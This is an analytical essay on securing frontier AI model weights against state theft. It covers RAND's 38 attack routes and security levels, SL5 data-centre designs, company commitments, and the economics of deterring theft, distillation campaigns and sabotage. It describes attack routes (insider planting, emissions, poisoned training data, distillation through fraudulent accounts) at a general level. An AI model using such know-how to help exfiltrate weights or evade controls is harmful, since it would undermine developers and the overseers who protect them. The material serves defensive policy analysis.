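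RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, defeating the system that checks logins, and getting around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other five are attacks on AI software and the models themselves; eavesdropping and getting into isolated networks; physical break-ins; compromised suppliers; and people the attacker can bribe, threaten or plant in a job.

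The experts then estimated the chance that a single operation of each grade would succeed by each of the 38 routes against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They gave an OC3 operation a better than 60% chance on 13 routes, an OC4 operation on 18, and an OC5 operation on 29.

Success here means completing a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. A theft that required three steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, would work only about half the time. But an attacker who fails at one step can usually try another route, so the weights are harder to protect when many routes are likely to work.

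RAND also used these scores to set the security levels. In general, it put each protective measure in the lowest level whose matching attacker had more than a 20% chance of succeeding on the route that the measure blocks, then adjusted the result on expert advice. Applying the rule to the published scores without those adjustments gives a rough idea of what a state could still try at each level.

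| Level | Routes it addresses | Further routes open to OC4 | Further routes open to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 27 | 28 |
| SL2 | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| SL3 | 29 | 8 | 9 |
| SL4 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| SL5 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are minimums, because a measure that stops a gang from bribing an employee may not stop a state. The eight further routes at SL3 include planting a job candidate, which an OC4 operation has a 40% to 60% chance of doing, and reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. A company at SL3 may be well protected against criminals and still have no defence designed for either of these routes.

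SL4 already requires defending against every route except a military takeover of the site, so SL5 differs mostly in how much better an OC5 attacker is at the same routes. An OC4 operation has a 20% to 40% chance of getting into an isolated network, compared with 60% to 80% for an OC5 operation. RAND mainly recommends doubling the number of independent layers of defense. If each layer stopped half of the attempts that reached it, four layers would let through about 6% of attempts and eight would let through about 0.4%. This calculation assumes the layers are independent, but one well-placed insider may get past several at once.

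The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against states. Some thought SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The scores roughly mark the middle of these opinions, and RAND (2024) gives reasons to think the scores are too low. Most of the advanced state operations its national-security interviewees knew about had never become public, and a state that already owns the tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

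### Designs for the top level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard that sets out some of what was missing. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, former officials and data-centre operators. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

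The draft assumes an OC5-level attacker. It mainly considers an AI company close to automating its own research, which would get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access. Such a company could keep its best models off the internet, which a company serving customers can't do.

The design puts one isolated network inside another. Researchers work on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet but can link several sites. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and only computers in an enclave can read the weights directly. All code must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

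The rooms follow the US government's rules for handling highly classified material. They have shielded walls, interlocking doors and no wireless devices, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe problems they can't yet solve. The chips need to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. Training data from outside may contain hidden attacks, and the best available screening can't reliably catch sophisticated ones. The group doesn't know whether any encrypted long-distance link would be safe from a state. If none is, a company could not easily train one model across several sites, because people would have to carry the updates between sites on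 drives.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower design that may be ready sooner, an SL5 data center that only runs finished models. It uses links that physically let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks companies or governments could build such data centers today with proven technology. The drawbacks are fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

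RAND's 2024 verdict is compatible with this one because running a finished model on fixed software is much simpler than developing a model. But a building of this kind protects a model only once the model is inside, so it would not help if a state had already copied the weights during training.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's main security standard, ASL-3, doesn't cover states that specifically target the company. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes it as suitable against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The standard limits outgoing data and requires two people to authorise certain actions, according to Anthropic's accompanying report. The policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but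 state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques.

According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer covers any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as senior as a leading researcher, so ASL-3 is meant to protect against fewer insiders than SL3.

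At that stage Anthropic still expected that if AI began to speed up research dramatically, it would need a higher standard to protect the weights from states. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and put its security plans in a separate roadmap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the items in the roadmap are public goals, not commitments.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, sets a target of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also describes a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security. The team spent most of its effort on measuring lost productivity and left physical security for later. In May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it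 planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

In its roadmap, Anthropic says its AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for that moment, but the Task Force doesn't aim to make SL5 achievable until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It leaves some details out of the public version to avoid helping them, so outsiders can't fully judge the plan.

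*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report, compares the other two companies' published frameworks with RAND's levels. For a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which doesn't cover criminal syndicates, insiders or states. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI's framework didn't commit to any concrete security measure, even for a model that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was a critic arguing for a government programme, and companies often revise these frameworks. The comparison covers only what they promised in 2025, and their actual defences may have been better.

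Outside estimates of actual defences are also rough. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, found that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It expects many of them to be outside the West, where they will be especially exposed. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank FAI, adds that the most common security standards weren't written for AI training. A company could therefore pass every usual audit and still leave its weights poorly protected.

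### Money, speed and years

Nobody has built a full SL5 site for a frontier model, so every estimate of its cost is a guess. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security programme but much less than the hundreds of billions a year that data-centre operators already plan to invest, according to IAPS. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's whole budget.

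The slowdown in research may matter more. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can't run new code on the model's weights until it has been tested and signed. To limit the slowdown, the draft lets AI-run experiments use unreviewed code on confined machines outside the enclaves. Anthropic has been testing how much its own work would slow down, but the roadmap doesn't give a figure. As an invented example, suppose the rules cut research speed by 20%. A year's work would then take 15 months, so a rival that ignored security and started three months behind would catch up, and the careful company would have protected a model that was no longer ahead.

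Chip makers need years to add new security features, and a company that wants them has to ask while the chip is still being designed. Shielded rooms are also much easier to include in a new building than to add later. The Task Force therefore wants AI companies to prepare now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies.

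This approach is cheaper than adopting SL5 today, and it suits people who disagree about when a model will be worth an OC5 operation. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide in time. A company that waits for proof that a state is after its weights may not get it until the weights have been stolen, and the six months start only then.

### Whether companies can do it without government

There are two arguments for government help, and each calls for a different kind. The first concerns incentives. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that pays for strong security also falls behind competitors that don't. Ladish thinks ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5.

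Rules that bind every company would deal with much of this without the government having to run anything. RAND studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and concluded that such a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and penalties. A regulator could start with reporting. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But rules in one country don't slow foreign competitors, so a government that imposed SL5 would still risk losing ground to them.

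The second argument is that companies lack abilities that only states have, and rules can't supply them. The clearest example is vetting employees. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers with increasingly strict vetting and monitoring, which they call the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance. They leave open whether it would be enough. An OC5 operation has a better than 80% chance of planting an employee at an ordinary technology company, and a private background check can't search classified files on foreign agents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, expects that companies may need support from their countries' intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5.

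Nevo's plan goes furthest. The government would first try out small sites that only run models. It would then own the SL5 data centres and run them with companies, much as it does the US national laboratories. Its spy agencies would warn companies about foreign plots and test their systems every quarter by attacking them with the methods of a hostile state.

The best evidence that companies need less than this is RAND's 2026 design, which relies on proven technology. But even a well-secured data centre needs trustworthy staff, so the design doesn't settle the argument about vetting. Closer ties with a government also carry a risk, because an agency that vets the staff and tests the defences would learn how to get in. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and it warns that a company is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services use their power at home.

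## Whether a higher price would deter the theft of a frontier model

A state that wants to steal a frontier model weighs costs and benefits like any other attacker, but a stolen model loses value unusually fast. An air force can use a stolen fighter design for decades, while today's best model may have a free equivalent within a year. Defenders who can't keep a state out forever may therefore be able to make the theft pointless by delaying it.

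### What the weights are worth

A thief avoids the cost of training the model, which RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computing as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 about 24 times as much, though it labels both estimates speculative. At GPT-4's price per unit of computing, GPT-5 would have cost roughly $250 million and Grok 4 $1.9 billion. Cheaper chips would lower both figures.

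The thief also avoids paying for the research behind the model, which can cost far more than the final training run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, but RAND cites analysts who think the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware altogether.

The military and intelligence value is much harder to estimate, because governments don't publish what it is worth to them. A spy agency could use stolen weights to search for software flaws or read intercepted messages, without an AI company watching its account. Commercial revenue gives some sense of scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. A foreign government couldn't collect that money with a stolen copy, because few customers would buy from it and earning that much would take an enormous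 number of chips.

The earlier example set V, the target's value to the state, at $5 billion, which is less than a month of that revenue. This might consist of $1 billion of training and research saved and $4 billion for the lead and the secret uses, though that split is a guess. A government expecting a war could easily put V ten times higher.

### How fast the value falls

Stolen weights give a state an advantage only until it can get an equally good model another way, most easily by downloading an open-weight one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models take longer to catch up on private tests than on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

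| Comparison | How far open models trail the best closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Public benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

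The cost of building an equally good model also falls over time. According to RAND, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a state that waited a year could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing.

Given these figures, it is reasonable to assume that a stolen model's value halves every six months, though the true rate could be slower. All the comparisons start from released models, and a thief might take a stronger, unreleased one. A state that used stolen weights to speed up its own AI research could also benefit long after the weights were out of date.

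### The state's decision, reworked

Suppose that defences delay the theft by d months and that V halves every h months. If the stolen weights are genuine and complete, the state's expected gain is

U = p × V × (1/2)^(d/h) − C

where p is its chance of success and C its cost. The table keeps p at 5% throughout.

| Assumptions | Value when the state gets the weights | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
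| No delay | $5 billion | $100 million | Gains $150 million |
| A year's delay, value halves every six months | $1.25 billion | $100 million | Loses $37.5 million |
| The same, but AI cuts the cost by about a third | $1.25 billion | $64 million | Loses $1.5 million |
| The same, but AI cuts the cost by nine-tenths | $1.25 billion | $10 million | Gains $52.5 million |
| A year's delay, value halves every 12 months, no saving from AI | $2.5 billion | $100 million | Gains $25 million |

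A year's delay is enough to deter the state in the second row if the attack costs $100 million, because the theft is no longer worthwhile once defences delay the state by about eight months. If AI cuts the cost to $10 million, the delay has to be about 28 months, which is longer than any lead in the previous table.

The $64 million comes from the earlier case in which labour and tools made up only 40% of the cost and AI made them ten times cheaper. Getting down to $10 million would require nearly everything in the operation to become ten times cheaper. That is plausible for an attack carried out entirely over a network, but much less so when the weights sit in an isolated building and the state has to recruit someone inside. Isolating the weights therefore lowers p and also makes the operation depend on things that AI doesn't make much cheaper.

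The most doubtful assumption in the table is that the state wants one particular model. An intruder who gets in a year late will usually take the company's newest model, which may be worth as much as the old one was when it was new. In that case the theft still gains the state about $150 million, the same as if the defences had caused no delay, although the state has spent a year without a stolen model. Delay works best against a state with a deadline, such as one preparing for a war. It also works if the company uses the year to move its newer models somewhere safer.

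Because weights go out of date quickly, a state that wants to stay at the frontier by stealing them also has to steal repeatedly, so it would try to keep its access after the first theft. Finding and expelling intruders is therefore more useful than it seems when a file needs copying only once, because it can protect the next model even if it may be too late for the first.

The result also depends heavily on p and V, whose values are invented here. If p were 10% instead of 5%, the delayed theft would gain $25 million even without any help from AI, and RAND's experts thought a state's chances against an ordinary technology company were much better than 10% on many routes. With V at $50 billion, the delayed theft would gain $525 million. But an operation that used the whole $1 billion budget of RAND's strongest grade of attacker would need a V above $20 billion to be profitable at a 5% chance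 of success, even with no delay. Small changes in C matter less than these uncertainties, which span a factor of ten or more.

### The risk of being caught

The calculation so far leaves out punishment. Suppose, as in the earlier sanctions example, that a state caught stealing a model would suffer $2 billion of harm. The state would forgo the cheap but delayed theft in the table, which gains $52.5 million, only if it believed there was more than a 2.6% chance of being caught and punished. It would forgo a cheap theft of a brand-new model, which gains $240 million, only if it believed that chance was above 12%.

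These chances look small, but the state has to expect both that the victim will identify it and that a government will act. The US reportedly shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce, which gives China reason to think heavy punishment unlikely. Repeated attempts increase the risk. At a 5% chance of success per attempt, a state needs about 20 attempts on average, and if each carries a 2% risk of punishment, the state has a 33% chance of being punished at least once in 20 attempts.

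A state that is caught can also lose its access, because the company will look for the intruder's other accounts and tools. That loss doesn't depend on any government's willingness to retaliate, so a state has more reason to expect it than sanctions.

### Copying the model through its answers

A company can get some of a frontier model's abilities without breaking into a data centre by distillation, which means training its own model on the frontier model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, according to Just Security.

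If each exchange cost ten cents, an invented price, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $15 million. The buyer gets only an imperfect imitation of the model, but is almost certain to get something. Suppose the imitation is worth a tenth of the stolen weights, or $500 million, and the campaign has a 90% chance of working. Its expected net gain would be $435 million, nearly three times that of the undelayed theft in the table. Distillation can therefore be the better choice even when the weights are poorly protected.

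It is hard to say that better protection of weights has pushed anyone towards distillation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI date the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered them. The accusations come from competitors of the accused companies and from a rival government, but the accounts of the separate campaigns are detailed and largely agree.

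Alibaba and Zhipu responded differently to Anthropic's defences. Alibaba's behaviour was *unchanged*. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the company quickly switched to a second. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, *moved* to other models. It tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff thought they were less protected. Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Withholding a model stops this kind of copying, but the developer loses the customers it could have served.

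The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This lowers q, the formula's term for the expected quality of the haul. A distiller who learns that some of the answers are worse than they look has to check all of them. But the company may wrongly suspect an honest customer and sell them bad answers.

Blocking distillation could make theft more attractive. Moonshot and Zhipu also release some of the best open-weight models. If they could no longer distil American models, open models would probably fall further behind and stolen weights would keep their value for longer. If that value halved every 12 months instead of every six, a theft that defences delayed by a year would be worthwhile again, as the last row of the table shows.

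### Know-how and the people who have it

A state can also steal the methods for building models. A RAND study that gathered 20 experts identified 44 ways to do this. The experts rated routes that rely on people, such as recruiting employees or getting them to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

Methods can be worth more than weights to a state that has its own chips and engineers. RAND estimates that each year, better methods triple what a unit of computing can achieve. At that rate, a developer using year-old methods needs about three times the computing to match a rival with current ones. A state that would otherwise spend $3 billion on a training run could get the same result for $1 billion with the newer methods.

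A stolen method can also improve several generations of models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce better-rated ones. A thief who had learned this method before researchers published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A state with few chips would gain much less, though it could sell the method to someone with more.

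RAND thinks a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more interested in the weights. But a state that finds the weights too hard to reach will probably try to steal the know-how next. RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows down researchers who need one another's ideas, and it can't stop someone from explaining their own part to a foreign agent.

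Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who joined the company in 2019, shows how much one employee can take without hacking anything. Between May 2022 and spring 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account, including details of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still employed at Google, he founded a Chinese AI company, Zhisuan, and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme.

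In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August, the judge threw out all the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

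The case is good evidence that employees can take valuable designs out of a company, but not that China recruits them to do so or that any state is moving from hacking to insiders. But RAND estimates that a strong state has a high chance of planting an employee, which is a reason to expect such a move. AI has done little to make recruiting people cheaper, but states could still turn to recruitment if other routes get harder.

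### Using an open model

Downloading an open model costs nothing and carries no risk of sanctions. Cloutier and colleagues think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. A state that wants AI for office work, translation or ordinary software therefore has little reason to steal a frontier model.

For hacking, however, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. For a spy agency, V is only the value of that difference. Better open models shrink the difference, which makes theft less worthwhile, but they also give the agency better tools for attacking everyone else.

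### Sanctions and chips

In February 2026, the US first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law designed to address trade secret theft. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the targets were a Russian broker, the broker's company (which traded as Operation Zero), and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

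In October the State Department used the law against five Chinese entities connected to Ding: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three related funds and partnerships. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The judge had thrown out the espionage convictions two months earlier, but the law requires only significant theft of trade secrets, not proof that a foreign state was behind it.

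This approach could deter companies and investors that want American money from using stolen technology. It would have almost no effect on an intelligence service that stole a model for its own use, because intelligence services don't raise money from investors.

Punishment also comes late. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after he began copying files. If he had taken a model's weights at the start, and their value had halved every six months, they would have lost more than 90% of it by his arrest. The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution, although each theft count carried up to ten years. A longer sentence might deter other employees more, but it would not penalize a foreign government.

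Limits on chip exports matter more to a government that wants to run a model for its whole economy than to a hacking unit that needs only a few copies. Running a model at that scale takes a great many chips, so a state that has few gets less from stolen weights. Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrain distillation, because processing the answers and training on them takes advanced chips. But a chip shortage makes it harder for a state to train its own model, which is a reason to steal a finished one. Strict chip limits may therefore make stolen weights more attractive to a hacking unit.

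Chip limits, like any sanction, are a weak punishment if they apply whatever the target does. The US already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so threatening to do so adds nothing to C. To deter theft, Washington would have to allow some sales and make it clear that it would stop them if a Chinese service stole a model. China could also retaliate. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

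### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a much heavier threat. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think no great power would let a rival be the only one to build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would sabotage the project first, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run, then by attacking a data centre's power supply, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre.

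If every government expects this, none has much reason to race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance, not theft, but it could affect a thief. A state that used stolen weights to race ahead in its own research might provoke sabotage, which would lower V. A state that used them only for spying would hardly expect an air strike, so the threat would do almost nothing to deter it.

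Critics, including researchers at RAND, dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can see a missile launch and knows it calls for a response, while AI research goes on inside ordinary-looking buildings and has no obvious point at which a rival must act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the moment when AI starts to improve itself would come too late, and be too hard to see, to serve as a red line. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is also hard to believe. Supporters can answer that Cold War red lines were vague too, and that a small chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may be enough to make a government careful.

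Sabotage may achieve more against an AI project than it did against Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet only delayed Iran's uranium enrichment, but a seven-month delay would erase an AI lead of four to seven months. However, a developer that keeps copies of its work can quickly restart a corrupted training run. A lasting delay would probably require damaging chips or buildings, which is far more likely to start a war.

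Making theft harder could also make sabotage more likely. A government that can copy its rival's best model has less to fear from the rival's lead, and so less reason to attack the data centre. If the rival moves the model into an isolated building at security level 5, the government can no longer copy it and knows less about what is happening inside, so it might choose sabotage out of fear. Rivals could reduce that danger by letting each other check how much computing a project uses, which doesn't require access to the weights.
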